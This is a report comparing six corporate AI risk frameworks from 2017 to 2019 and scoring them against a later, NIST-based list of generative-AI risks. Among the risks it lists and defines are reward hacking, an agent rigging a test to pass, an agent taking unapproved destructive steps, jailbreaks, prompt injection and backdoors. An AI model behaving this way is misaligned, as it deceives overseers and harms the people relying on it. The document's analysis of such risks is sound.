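# How well corporate AI risk frameworks written before 2020 anticipated the risks of general-purpose models

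## What were the corporate AI risk frameworks of 2017 to 2019?

A risk framework is a published document that lists risks for an organisation to manage, often with a control (a safeguard that an auditor can test) for each. Between 2017 and 2019, professional bodies for auditors, two large accounting firms, a management consultancy and Microsoft published such frameworks for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their readers worked in companies that used software built for one job, such as scoring loans, screening payments for fraud or answering routine customer questions. Within about four years, many of the same companies were using large language models, which read and write ordinary language and are not built for a single job. Because the frameworks were written before that change, their lists of risks can be read as forecasts and checked.

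### The six documents

Six of these frameworks make up the record examined here.

- The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence* opens a three-part series in which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association of that profession, set out a framework for auditing AI.
- KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is the companion paper to a matrix of AI risks and controls that the accounting firm's British arm drew up with internal auditors from five large UK companies.
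- ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a white paper from the professional association for information-technology auditors, on how to audit AI with tools they already had.
- McKinsey Quarterly's *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, from April 2019, is the consultancy's article for executives on where AI risks come from and which controls answer them.
- PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from later in 2019, sorts the concerns of companies that design or deploy AI under five headings.
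- Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, catalogued 17 ways in which such systems fail, in a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

All six frameworks are public, date from before 2020, address organisations and are specific enough to score. The last condition rules out much of what was in print. PwC counted more than 70 recent documents on ethical principles for AI and noted that businesses found it hard to turn the principles into daily decisions. KPMG's working group similarly complained that the publications on AI risk it found in 2017 typically lacked the detail for practical use. A principle such as "AI should be fair" is also useless as a forecast, because no later event could show that it had missed something.

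BigDATAwire's *Frameworks Seek to Control AI* (2019) reported on a second KPMG framework, called AI in Control, and on one from the US federal contractor Booz Allen Hamilton that ranked AI projects by the harm they might do, from annoyance to physical injury. The six frameworks covered here are therefore a sample, and they vary in detail. KPMG counted 78 risks, while the IIA's first paper lists seven and leaves the detail to its sequels, and a longer list is more likely to include whatever happens later. KPMG, PwC and McKinsey also sell advice on the risks they describe. The Microsoft and Harvard catalogue fits least well with the others, because Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote it for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers and chose not to prescribe technical remedies. It is included because Microsoft used it to change how its whole organisation checks software for security.

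### Risks, controls and auditors

A control is a procedure or technical measure that makes a risk less likely or less harmful and that an auditor can test, unlike a general instruction to use AI responsibly. ISACA recommends that auditors compile a risk and control matrix, a table that lists each risk beside its controls. The McKinsey chart *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them* has such an entry for slow reaction to a failing model. Its example is a fraud model that a company keeps using after criminals have changed their methods and the model has become much worse at telling fraud from honest payments. The controls are to rank all models by their importance and by the cost of a false alarm, and to monitor the high-risk ones more often. An auditor can test these controls by asking for the ranking and the monitoring reports, then checking whether the report dates match the schedule.

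External auditors work for an outside firm and examine a company's financial statements. Internal audit is the function inside an organisation that independently checks whether managers are handling risks and whether controls work. Internal auditors report to management and the board's audit committee, while external auditors' reports go to shareholders and regulators as well as the board, according to IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit versus External Audit* (2020). Internal audit also covers more than the accounts. IIA UK's *What is internal audit?* mentions reputation, growth, environmental impact and the treatment of employees. This wider remit helps to explain why internal auditors took up AI early, since a biased recruitment tool can run for years without showing up in the financial statements.

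Internal audit is the third of what large companies call the three lines of defence, a scheme set out in the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). In a bank, the first line is roughly the head of lending, who owns the risk that a loan model goes wrong and runs the daily controls. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who help to design those controls and monitor them. They have some independence from the lending department, but they belong to management and may rewrite the controls themselves, so in the IIA's view they cannot give the board a truly independent analysis. Internal audit checks the work of both lines and reports to the board. External auditors and regulators stand outside the structure. The IIA has since dropped "defense" from the name, and its update describes the lines as roles that people carry out at the same time,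 so one team may hold both first-line and second-line duties.

An audit also needs a standard to measure against. The IIA defines assurance, an auditor's statement of confidence, as the result of a comparison with "established criteria", so someone must write down beforehand what the system should do. The most basic criterion for an AI system is its intended use, the specific task for which a company built and approved it. McKinsey's chart puts an independent review of intended use in the first stage of a project, before the data-handling stage, and later lists tests on fresh data to confirm that the model suits that use.

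### COBIT

Two of the six documents, KPMG's and ISACA's, build on COBIT, ISACA's general framework for governing information technology. ISACA launched it in 1996, according to its *Celebrating Three Decades of COBIT*, and the name then stood for Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology. The white paper on auditing AI uses the COBIT 2019 edition, which ISACA describes as a framework for the whole organisation, not just its IT department. This edition has 40 governance and management objectives, according to *COBIT as a Framework for Enterprise Governance of IT*. They cover areas including budgets, suppliers, security and recovery from breakdowns.

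ISACA's white paper works through one example of how an auditor might apply COBIT to AI. A practice under COBIT's objective on business process controls requires a company to trace each piece of business information to the event that produced it and the people accountable for it. For an AI system, ISACA takes this to mean keeping records good enough to explain the rationale behind every decision. COBIT supplies measures of success, such as the number of incidents in which staff cannot recover a transaction's history. The auditor then checks the records to judge whether the AI's decision looks appropriate, given the inputs and the use case.

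ISACA did not think auditors needed a new framework for AI. It advised them to remember how they had first audited cloud computing, to look at governance and controls, and to leave the algorithms to specialists. KPMG's group considered several established frameworks and chose COBIT because it covers the governance of a company's IT, "which, arguably, is where AI is best located". That was a sensible judgement in 2018, because the AI in most companies was one more IT system, with an owner and a purpose. The choice also made the new AI lists look much like ordinary IT checklists, with headings such as supplier management, change management, access and business continuity.

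### AI in companies before 2020

Businesses had little AI to audit. KPMG wrote in 2018 that many were putting software robots into operation and only beginning to experiment with what it called true AI. A software robot, or bot, then meant a program that operates other programs through its own account, usually by fixed rules. It might copy figures from an invoice into a payment system. ISACA thought that most enterprises had not yet begun to consider what AI might do for them. KPMG polled more than 120 internal auditors at its conferences in November 2016 and November 2017, and about four in five lacked confidence in how their organisations governed AI.

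Companies that used AI used it for particular tasks. The IIA's examples from 2017 include recognising faces in photographs, recommending books, planning delivery routes and analysing credit. PwC mentions detecting fraud, vetting CVs and loan applications, and chatbots that help customers with simple questions. For a typical customer-service chatbot of the time, a designer listed the questions it should recognise and wrote the answers. One of the two banks in McKinsey Quarterly's article was applying AI and advanced analytics to its call centre, mortgage decisions, customer relationships and treasury. This was ambitious for 2019, but each use had a defined purpose.

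Such systems are usually called narrow AI. KPMG's glossary defines narrow (or weak) AI as systems that excel at narrowly defined tasks, such as playing chess or detecting fraud, and contrasts it with strong AI, which would have the full breadth and flexibility of human reasoning. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks its maker did not list in advance. Large language models are the main example. General-purpose models fit neither of KPMG's categories well, because a model can be far too versatile to count as narrow and still reason quite unlike a person.

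### Two models in one bank

The difference is easiest to see if a loan-scoring model and a language model are at work in the same bank.

To build the loan-scoring model, the bank collects past applications, the decisions its underwriters made and, ideally, a record of which borrowers later defaulted. KPMG's glossary uses this very case to explain machine learning, and compares the result to logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In that method the estimated probability of default is

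p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a fact from the application, such as income or existing debt, and each b is a weight that the training procedure chooses so that the estimates fit the past cases. Suppose the bank refuses any loan for which p exceeds 0.05. The model's whole behaviour is then to take in a fixed set of facts and return one number, which the bank compares with 0.05.

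Testing a lending model is laborious but straightforward in principle. The bank holds back some old loans from the training data, runs the model on them and counts how often it was wrong. It can also compare refusal rates between men and women, and repeat the exercise every quarter. Or it can choose a simpler model, as the second bank in McKinsey Quarterly's article did for a customer-facing process. That bank ruled out the more complex and opaque algorithms and accepted some loss of predictive power because it wanted to see how the model reached its decisions.

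Now suppose the bank licenses a language model for the same lending office. The developer trained it on a vast range of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions. A loan officer can paste in an application and ask for a summary, a refusal letter, a Polish translation of the letter, a spreadsheet formula, or an opinion on whether the applicant seems reliable. Nobody at the bank approved that last use, but the software processes it like any other request. The bank has no record of past outcomes against which to check every possible answer. It can usefully test the summaries and the letters separately, but the results are little help in predicting how the model will handle a request that somebody first thinks of next month. The bank also cannot switch to a transparent formula, as McKinsey's bank did, because such a formula cannot write letters.

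The contrast is weaker when a bank puts the language model behind a form that only drafts refusal letters. Much of the older method then applies again, because the system has an intended use and an auditor can sample the letters. The method is hardest to apply where staff or customers can type whatever they like, because a user can give the system a new task in one sentence, without any of the reviews the bank would require for a new loan model.

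### Timeline

The IIA's series was the earliest of the six. The IIA's Dutch institute lists Part I under 26 October 2017 and Part III under 11 February 2018.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 to February 2018 | The IIA publishes its three-part framework |
| 2018 | KPMG and ISACA publish theirs |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages to predict the next word |
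| April 2019 | McKinsey Quarterly publishes its article |
| 2019, after a survey in May and June | PwC publishes its guide |
| November 2019 | Siva Kumar and colleagues publish their catalogue |
| 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, which can attempt a new task from a few examples in its input |
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| 2025 and 2026 | Use of agents becomes widespread: AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and accounts, choosing the steps themselves |

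The IIA, KPMG and ISACA wrote their frameworks before GPT-2, and the other three published theirs after it. The newest of the six was three years old when ChatGPT appeared. At the time, the people writing corporate frameworks had little contact with those developing language models. BigDATAwire reported on the new frameworks on 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, and its article covered bias, trust and the explanation of algorithmic decisions.

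## What did each framework tell companies to worry about?

The frameworks from 2017 and 2018 all came from auditing and were written to give auditors something to check. Two of the three from 2019 were for executives, who mainly needed to know which projects deserved their attention, and the last described how machine learning breaks. The difference in readers explains much of why the six documents list different risks and vary in how many controls they offer.

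### The IIA's seven risks

The IIA wrote for internal auditors who were new to the subject, and told them that they did not have to be data scientists to understand what AI could do. Its first paper defines AI as a broad term for technologies that make machines "smart", and puts machine learning, image recognition and natural-language processing under that heading. An algorithm, in the IIA's explanation, is a set of rules for the machine to follow, and the errors and biases of the people who develop it affect how well it performs. Seven risks follow:

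1. The technology contains human biases that nobody has identified.
2. The technology contains human errors of logic.
3. Inadequate testing and oversight lead to ethically questionable results.
4. AI products and services cause harm, and the organisation loses money or reputation.
5. Customers or other stakeholders do not accept the organisation's AI.
6. Competitors leave the organisation behind because it has not invested in AI.
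7. The investment in AI does not bring an acceptable return.

The last three risks are commercial. The sixth even conflicts with the others, because a company can reduce it by adopting AI sooner. The fourth is so broad that it would cover almost any later accident with AI and gives an auditor little idea of what to test. The first two follow from the IIA's view that an algorithm's faults come from something a person put there. That view fits a badly chosen rule or a skewed set of loan records, but it fits less well when nobody on the project can trace a system's failures to a decision of their own.

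The IIA sorted AI systems into four types borrowed from Arend Hintze, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Reactive machines, such as a chess program, always respond to the same situation in the same way. Limited-memory machines can also use the recent past, as a self-driving car does when it changes lanes to avoid an obstacle it noticed a moment ago. A machine with "theory of mind" would recognise that others have thoughts and expectations, and a self-aware machine would also know its own internal states. In the IIA's example of a pedestrian in the road, a limited-memory car treats the pedestrian as an obstacle. A car with theory of mind would understand that the pedestrian expects it to stop, and a self-aware car would stop because it would want the same in the pedestrian's place. The IIA believed that most machines of 2017 belonged to the first two types and that research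 would bring practical uses of the other two.

This scheme ranks machines by how closely they resemble a mind. A ranking by how many different tasks a system can do, or by what it can do without anyone's approval, would have been more useful to an auditor, because both affect how much there is to test. Language models are also hard to place in the scheme, because they can write sensibly about what a pedestrian expects whether or not they have anything like a theory of mind.

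The scheme also led the IIA to put one problem too far in the future. It expected the "black box" problem, where nobody can follow how a system works, to grow as organisations moved to the third and fourth types, which it now described as machines that learn on their own or communicate with each other. But machines that learned from data were already in use, and many were hard to explain. Elsewhere in the paper, the IIA writes about organisations handing decisions to opaque algorithms.

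The first paper set out six components of an audit. In its second paper, the IIA rearranged them into three components with seven elements:

- **AI strategy** covers cyber resilience (the ability to resist, react to and recover from attacks) and staff competencies.
- **Governance** covers data architecture and infrastructure, data quality, and the measurement of performance.
- **The human factor** covers ethics and the black box.

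Across the second and third papers, the IIA gives about two dozen audit objectives for these elements, each with suggested procedures. It calls them examples to adapt, and their quality varies a good deal. One of the better ones concerns the reliability of algorithms and their data, and its procedure is the right test for a loan-scoring model. The auditor samples the raw data that go into the system, then verifies that the organisation compares the system's results with real-world outcomes and corrects any discrepancies.

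The procedure for bias is weaker. The IIA's third paper tells auditors to compare an AI project's intended and actual results and, if they differ, to determine whether bias is the cause. It does not explain how to determine this, and the comparison would miss any bias already present in the intended results. The suggested procedure for assurance over managers' controls is to "embrace robotics and other forms of AI" in audit work, which does not test those controls.

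The cases in these papers show more clearly which systems the IIA had in mind. The third paper opens with security robots, one of which fell into a fountain while on patrol. Another robot reportedly ran over a 16-month-old child in a shopping centre. The second paper cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to exclude people by race. It also describes how people used fake accounts based in Russia to buy advertisements on divisive issues before the 2016 US presidential election. Facebook responded with tighter policies, more human review and a way for users to report abuse, and the IIA matched each measure to a part of its framework. The worry in the Facebook cases was what outsiders might do with a company's working system, which the seven risks cover only in very general terms.

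The IIA gives a lending case as an example of algorithm bias. A customer who has long repaid loans on time looks low-risk, but has relied on tax benefits that are about to expire to keep up with mortgage payments. A model trained on the repayment record does not account for this, and the lender may face a sudden rise in defaults. Most specialists would now call this a change in conditions that the training data do not reflect, and would reserve "bias" for unfair treatment. The IIA recommended better data and guidance from subject experts, which is sound advice for a model that predicts one thing.

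The IIA also took a view on how AI would spread, opening its second paper with AutoML, a Google project in which one machine-learning algorithm learns to build others. Jeff Dean, a Google engineer, hoped such tools would raise the number of organisations solving machine-learning problems from thousands to millions. If that happened, internal auditors would soon meet many more models built by their own colleagues. AI did reach millions of organisations, but largely through access to a few very large models that others had built.

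### KPMG's 78 risks and 106 controls

KPMG wrote for a wider readership than the IIA. Its paper takes the perspective of internal audit but also addresses risk managers, chief information officers, security officers and the people who build AI systems. The working group started from the AI activities in its members' own organisations, listed the risks, outlined controls and sorted the result into categories, with additional input from an AI vendor and a professor of data science. Starting from real projects made the list unusually concrete, but it also meant that the list reflected what five large British companies and their advisers were doing with AI in 2017.

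The paper defines AI in more than one way. In the opening summary, true AI means systems that can "interpret natural language and also learn to find the right answers" without being programmed with them. The appendix first defines AI as computers learning to use data to speed up and automate decisions that bring growth and profit, then more broadly as machines that think like people. These definitions do not fit together well, since one of KPMG's examples of narrow AI, a fraud detector that handles no language, would fail the definition in the summary.

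KPMG published the number of risks and controls in each of its 17 categories:

| Category | Risks | Controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strategy | 1 | 2 |
| Governance | 7 | 8 |
| Human resource management | 4 | 5 |
| Supplier management | 4 | 4 |
| Risk management and compliance | 2 | 6 |
| Enterprise architecture | 6 | 7 |
| Data and model governance | 7 | 10 |
| Programme governance and management | 3 | 4 |
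| AI development | 10 | 16 |
| Business process controls | set for each system | set for each system |
| Logging and monitoring | 2 | 3 |
| Security management | 5 | 5 |
| Identity and access management | 7 | 13 |
| IT change management | 4 | 5 |
| IT operations | 7 | 7 |
| Business continuity | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge management | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **78** | **106** |

The columns add up to KPMG's totals, both of which the firm repeated in its sales leaflet, *Uncover the full potential of artificial intelligence* (2019). Two categories, AI development and identity and access management, contain 29 of the 106 controls. The totals exclude business process controls because KPMG left each company to write its own for each system. A company would naturally use this category to record what a particular system must get right, so the framework depends on somebody knowing what the system is for.

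Each entry in the full matrix states a risk, rates how specific it is to AI, gives a control and names the COBIT process the control belongs to. The "AI specificity" rating is useful because KPMG acknowledged that many of its risks and controls built on existing ones. For example, a company needs a complete inventory of its AI systems, just as it does for its other software. KPMG expected the AI inventory to be harder than it sounded, because staff could easily adopt AI without telling the IT department, as they had with cloud services.

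Rollback, which KPMG discusses under business continuity, is much more specific to AI. The risk is that a system that keeps learning in use will change itself until its results are invalid or more dangerous than the company will accept. Ordinary software does not do this. The control is to log changes in detail and have a working way to reverse them. The obvious COBIT counterpart is the process for managing continuity. An auditor could test the control by asking staff to restore last month's version and checking that it gives last month's answers.

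Some of the most technical material in the paper comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley and colleagues, which describes why such systems become expensive and risky to maintain. KPMG picked out four of its points:

- **Entanglement** means that a change to any one input can alter the effect of all the others, so engineers cannot improve one part of a model in isolation.
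- **Undeclared consumers** are other systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. They can also create hidden feedback loops.
- **Unstable data dependencies** arise when an input changes its behaviour over time, perhaps because it comes from another model. Even an improvement to the input can then do damage.
- **Changes in the external world** affect a model that interacts with it directly, and the external world is rarely stable.

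KPMG also paid unusual attention to the people around a system. Once AI ran a process, a company might lose the staff who knew how the process worked, and then be unable to check the results or keep operating during a breakdown. KPMG thought this loss would be harder to repair if the AI belonged to a supplier. If the company wanted to leave the supplier, the two might have to settle who owned what the system had learned from the company's data. KPMG therefore suggested that companies consider a "learning owner" as well as an owner for the system and one for the data.

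Another concern was whether controls could act quickly enough. KPMG used "risk velocity" for how fast a risk materialises and "control velocity" for how fast controls must operate. Monthly reviews are of little use against a system that can repeat an error thousands of times in an afternoon. KPMG also doubted whether companies could apply their usual rules for approving software changes to a system that changed its own weights. It acknowledged that it had not solved all of these issues.

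The paper mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the fear of mass unemployment, then sets both aside. KPMG did not dismiss these concerns, but chose to cover practical risks for organisations adopting the technology. That choice is reasonable in a guide for auditors, but it means the longest of the six lists is deliberately limited to nearer-term risks.

### Auditing governance or auditing algorithms

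ISACA wrote its white paper for IT auditors, and thought that good ones already had most of the skills they needed. It kept its definition of AI flexible, but offered as a guide Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of the field as the study of "intelligent agents", devices that perceive their surroundings and act to maximise their chance of reaching a goal. (This sense of "agent" is wider than the one used for the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and could include a thermostat with a learning program.) ISACA added that AI does not always follow predetermined rules, whereas the IIA described an algorithm as a set of rules.

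Although this definition is about systems that act, ISACA's examples of risk are about plans. It gives four for an AI strategy:

- IT plans do not match the needs of the business.
- IT plans are inconsistent with what the organisation expects or requires.
- Staff translate the strategic plan badly into tactical plans.
- Governance structures fail to make anyone accountable for the AI function.

All four would apply equally to payroll software. ISACA also lists nine challenges, each with a suggested answer, but most are difficulties for the auditor, such as unsettled definitions, a lack of precedents and a steep learning curve. Only the ninth, the risk from suppliers when a company outsources AI development, is plainly a risk to the company. ISACA expected outsourcing to be routine because data scientists were scarce, and warned that understanding of a company's AI would be spread across its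 suppliers and might eventually be lost.

ISACA advised auditors to check governance and leave the algorithms to specialists because it thought people who worried about AI being a black box had misunderstood the auditor's job. Auditors had examined networks without testing every communication protocol in depth, and in its view they did not need to examine a model's inner workings either.

In the IIA's second paper, by contrast, Hans Nieuwlands, the head of the IIA's Dutch institute, says that audits of AI need to address the logic used in designing the algorithms. One of the IIA's objectives is assurance over the reliability of the algorithms themselves. The disagreement matters because many AI failures happen while the governance looks fine. For example, a bank can have a named owner for its model, complete logs and a signed approval, and still refuse too many good borrowers.

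ISACA's division of labour has a precedent in OCC 2011-12, a US bank regulator's guidance on model risk, which ISACA cites. Under that guidance, banks have people independent of a model's developers check that the model is sound, so an IT auditor at a large bank can rely on those specialists. Most other companies had no department for this in 2018, and ISACA mentions the shortage of qualified people. At a company without such specialists, nobody would examine the algorithm if the IT auditor didn't.

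ISACA also claimed that COBIT 2019 and other existing frameworks could handle most of the AI uses that auditors would meet. It thought existing law was enough for the time being too, citing American rules on health records and fair lending and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. ISACA limited its claim to existing uses and expected specific standards for AI to follow. It was probably right about most of what auditors would have found in 2018, but it didn't tell them what signs would show that companies' use of AI had outgrown the old frameworks.

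### Two guides for executives

McKinsey Quarterly's article of April 2019 leaves the audit profession behind and speaks to the executives who approve AI projects. It discusses AI together with advanced analytics, and its examples are mostly models that use large amounts of customer data. The risks come from five "pain points":

- **Data difficulties.** Companies draw on more and more unstructured data and can reveal something sensitive by accident. A hospital might remove a patient's name from one part of a record and leave it in the doctor's notes.
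- **Technology troubles.** Faults in the surrounding systems can spoil the results. One financial institution's compliance software missed trading problems because its data feeds no longer included all customer trades.
- **Security snags.** Criminals can combine apparently harmless marketing, health and financial data to create false identities.
- **Misbehaving models.** A model can be unstable or biased, or can refuse somebody a loan without giving them any idea of how to change the outcome.
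- **Interaction issues.** People may fail to take over from a machine in time, or may overrule it when it is right.

Most of these are ordinary operational failures, and including them is one of the article's strengths. The compliance software in the example could fail even if it was well designed, because the damage came from a missing data feed. A company that examined only its models would have overlooked the missing feed.

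The article also has an exhibit listing what AI could harm for individuals, organisations and society. For individuals, the list covers physical safety, privacy and reputation, digital safety, finances and equal treatment. For organisations, McKinsey lists financial and non-financial performance, legal compliance and reputation, and for society, national security, economic and political stability, and infrastructure. This is much broader than the IIA's list, in which harm matters mainly because the organisation could lose money or reputation. But the exhibit is weak as a forecast, because "political stability" names something AI might damage without describing how, and a company could not design a control from it.

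McKinsey's interactive chart, *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them*, is more specific and groups 15 risks by project stage. Unethical use is a risk when a company conceives a project. Data management risks include incomplete or inaccurate data and poorly secured personal data. Model development risks include unrepresentative data, discriminatory results and unstable performance. During implementation, the risks include poorly designed technology and insufficiently trained staff. The last stage covers the model in use, where risks include slow responses to a failing model. The chart lists controls for each risk and others for the whole enterprise.

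When risks are arranged by stage, a manager can see when to act, which neither the IIA's elements nor KPMG's categories make very clear. The arrangement works best if the company carries out every stage itself. A company that rents a finished model doesn't collect the training data or develop the model, so it relies on the supplier to apply the controls for those stages.

PwC also wrote for senior executives, especially at companies that had begun to use AI without much thought about its consequences. In its survey of around 250 executives, only 25% of the businesses using or trying AI said they would definitely prioritise an AI system's ethical implications before investing in it. PwC does not define AI. It begins with tasks that AI was taking over, and its concerns are mainly about decisions about people.

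The guide has five dimensions: governance; ethics and regulation; interpretability and explainability; robustness and security; and bias and fairness. PwC treats governance as the foundation for the other four, and reduces it to questions such as who is accountable and whether results are consistent and reproducible. The discussion of fairness is the most careful of the five. PwC accepts that no decision can be fair to all parties, and advises a company to choose a specific definition of fairness, communicate it and design the system to meet it. An auditor could then check the system against that definition.

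PwC's practical guide covers most of the risks in a single paragraph: biased decisions, difficulty interpreting and explaining those decisions, displacement of workers, greater inequality, and physical harm ranging from individual injury to mass killing by autonomous weapons. Its security section adds the risk that someone could compromise or hijack a system. PwC sorted AI risks elsewhere into six categories (performance, security, control, economic, societal and ethical), but the guide, which is the document scored here, does not include them.

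The guide's remedies cover far fewer risks than it raises. Nothing in the five dimensions, for example, would help a retailer address autonomous weapons. The guide lists no controls for individual risks and refers readers to PwC's own toolkit of diagnostics and software. PwC was more hopeful about technology than the IIA was. It expected the next generation of AI to be increasingly "self-aware", by which it meant able to detect and correct its own faults and unethical decisions. The IIA had used the same word to describe a conscious machine.

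### Failures with and without an attacker

The November 2019 catalogue by Siva Kumar and colleagues covers machine learning, the part of AI in which systems learn from data. It does not cover strategy, staffing or return on investment. It was meant to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers shared names for the ways such systems fail, and it divides the failures by whether someone caused them on purpose.

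Eleven of the 17 are intentional attacks. Some alter a model's input, either by changing the data slightly or by placing a misleading object in the physical world. Others corrupt the training data. Three extract something the owner wanted to keep private: facts about the training data, whether a particular record was in it, or a working copy of the model. An attacker may also repurpose a system for a task its maker did not intend. The remaining four come through suppliers and software, and include a dishonest provider of machine-learning services and a hidden trigger, or backdoor, planted in a model.

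The other six failures need no attacker:

- **Reward hacking:** a system finds an unintended way to score well on the measure it was trained to maximise.
- **Side effects:** a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal.
- **Distributional shift:** conditions in use differ from those in training, and the system does not adapt.
- **Natural adversarial examples:** a system fails on difficult inputs that nobody designed to fool it.
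- **Common corruption:** ordinary disturbances, such as blur or noise in an image, cause errors.
- **Incomplete testing:** the developers have not tested the system under realistic conditions.

This catalogue is the only one of the six frameworks organised entirely around what goes wrong inside or immediately around a model. KPMG's "changes in the external world" and the IIA's case of the expiring tax benefits both describe something close to distributional shift, but neither uses a technical term that an engineer could look up. The catalogue explains reward hacking precisely, but a lawyer or an auditor has to look elsewhere to learn who should prevent it and what evidence would show that they had.

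### The six compared

The risk counts in the table below aren't directly comparable, because the frameworks divide risks at different levels of detail. KPMG counts each row of a detailed matrix, while the IIA's fourth risk alone could cover several dozen of those rows. Documents of similar length can also differ widely in how much content they have. Many of PwC's 19 pages are mostly design, and tables from COBIT fill much of ISACA's 12. None of the six frameworks explicitly states what kind of system it assumes, so the last column describes the kind that best fits its examples and controls.

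| Framework | Length | Number of risks | Controls | Assumed type of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA, 2017–18 | 26 pages in three papers | 7 listed, others in the text | About two dozen audit objectives with suggested procedures | Models that predict or classify, and some physical robots |
| KPMG, 2018 | About 20 pages, plus the matrix | 78 in 17 categories | 106 | Systems that run a business process and go on learning |
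| ISACA, 2018 | 12 pages | 4 examples, plus 9 challenges for auditors | Taken from COBIT, with one worked example | One more IT system, often built by a supplier |
| McKinsey, April 2019 | One article and an interactive chart | 5 pain points, 15 risks in the chart | Given for each risk in the chart | Predictive models built on company data |
| PwC, 2019 | 19 pages | About 6 in one paragraph, under 5 dimensions | None listed for individual risks | Systems that make or support decisions about people |
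| Microsoft and Harvard, November 2019 | One short paper | 17 | None, by choice | Trained classifiers and systems that learn from rewards |

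## How can a list of risks be scored as a forecast?

KPMG listed 78 risks and the IIA listed seven, but we can't tell from a list's length how many of the risks companies later faced were on it. Measuring that requires a fixed list of later risks and a rule for deciding whether a framework anticipated each one. The scorer has to settle both before checking the frameworks, because small choices in either can change the score a lot.

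### A yardstick from outside

The list of later risks used to score the old frameworks should come from somebody with no stake in how they perform, because the choice of risks can determine the result. The auditors of 2018 will seem to have foreseen nearly everything if the list has biased decisions, unexplained refusals, poor data, careless suppliers and models that become outdated, but almost nothing if it has AI-written malware, fake sexual images and agents that delete files. All of these are real problems, so a scorer could defend either list.

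One option is to count incidents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 3,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. But the count depends heavily on which incidents become public, and a bank that catches its own model leaking customer data may never disclose it.

A published list of risks is a better starting point. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines twelve risks that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) creates or makes worse. This volume is usually called the Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1. Like the six frameworks, it was written for organisations. NIST consulted a public working group and had no reason to make KPMG look good or bad.

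One of the twelve risks needs narrowing. NIST's "information security" covers both AI that helps people attack other systems, for instance by writing malware, and attacks on AI systems themselves. If the yardstick combined the two, a framework that warned in 2018 about tampering with training data would get credit for foreseeing AI-written phishing emails, which are a very different risk. In this row, the yardstick therefore counts only AI that helps attackers.

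Three rows are new. "Instruction attacks" covers attacks on a model through ordinary language. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. NIST describes both, but puts jailbreaking under dangerous content and prompt injection under information security, so neither has its own row.

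The other new rows cover risks that NIST deliberately left out. It limited the profile to risks that already had evidence and excluded speculative ones from more advanced systems, which was reasonable in July 2024, before agents were widely used. "Harmful autonomous action" means that a system with access to tools or accounts does damage through a step nobody approved, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder by mistake. "Departure from intent" means that a system works towards something its developer or user did not want, such as an agent rigging a test to get a pass mark. If that agent also destroys files in the process, the case belongs in both rows.

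| Row | What it covers | Closest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons knowledge | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| 2. Confabulation | Confident statements that are false or invented | False or misleading information |
| 3. Dangerous or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Exposure to toxic content |
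| 4. Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal and sensitive data | Compromise of privacy |
| 5. Environmental impact | Resources consumed in training and running models | Environmental harm |
| 6. Bias and homogenisation | Unfair or uneven results for different groups, and outputs that are too alike | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance |
| 7. Human reliance on AI | People who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become attached to it | Overreliance and unsafe use |
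| 8. Information integrity | False or misleading material produced at scale | Disinformation at scale; polluted information |
| 9. Help for attackers | Easier hacking, phishing and malware | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| 10. Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | Devaluation of human effort |
| 11. Abusive sexual images | Fake sexual images of real adults, and child sexual abuse material | Fraud and targeted manipulation; toxic content |
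| 12. Suppliers and components | Outside data, models or software that nobody has vetted or can trace | Security vulnerabilities, in part |
| 13. Instruction attacks | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 14. Harmful autonomous action | Damage from a step that nobody approved | No close match |
| 15. Departure from intent | Pursuit of something the developer or user did not want | AI pursuing its own goals |

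The right-hand column compares the yardstick with the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues took 1,612 risks from 65 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The repository has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. This check is not fully independent, because NIST's profile is one of the repository's sources.

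The history of the repository gives some support to the new rows. Slattery and colleagues first tried to fit every risk into a 2022 classification of risks from language models. The risks that most often didn't fit, and that they had to make room for, included attacks on AI systems and failures of AI safety. Rows 13 to 15 cover roughly the same risks.

The yardstick has no row for several MIT subdomains, including opaque models, unreliable performance, job losses and the concentration of power. The six frameworks therefore get no credit for their extensive coverage of black boxes and failing models, and PwC gets none for its warning about displaced workers. The narrower security row also leaves out stolen models and counts poisoned training data only if it arrives through a supplier, which disadvantages the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue most. So the yardstick tests whether a framework anticipated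 what general-purpose models changed, but it is a poor test of how useful the framework was when it was written.

The new rows also depart from the rule that the list should come from an outside source. They cover exactly the risks that anyone scoring in 2026 would expect the old frameworks to have missed. A reader who distrusts these rows can score the frameworks on the first twelve alone.

### From a passage to a number

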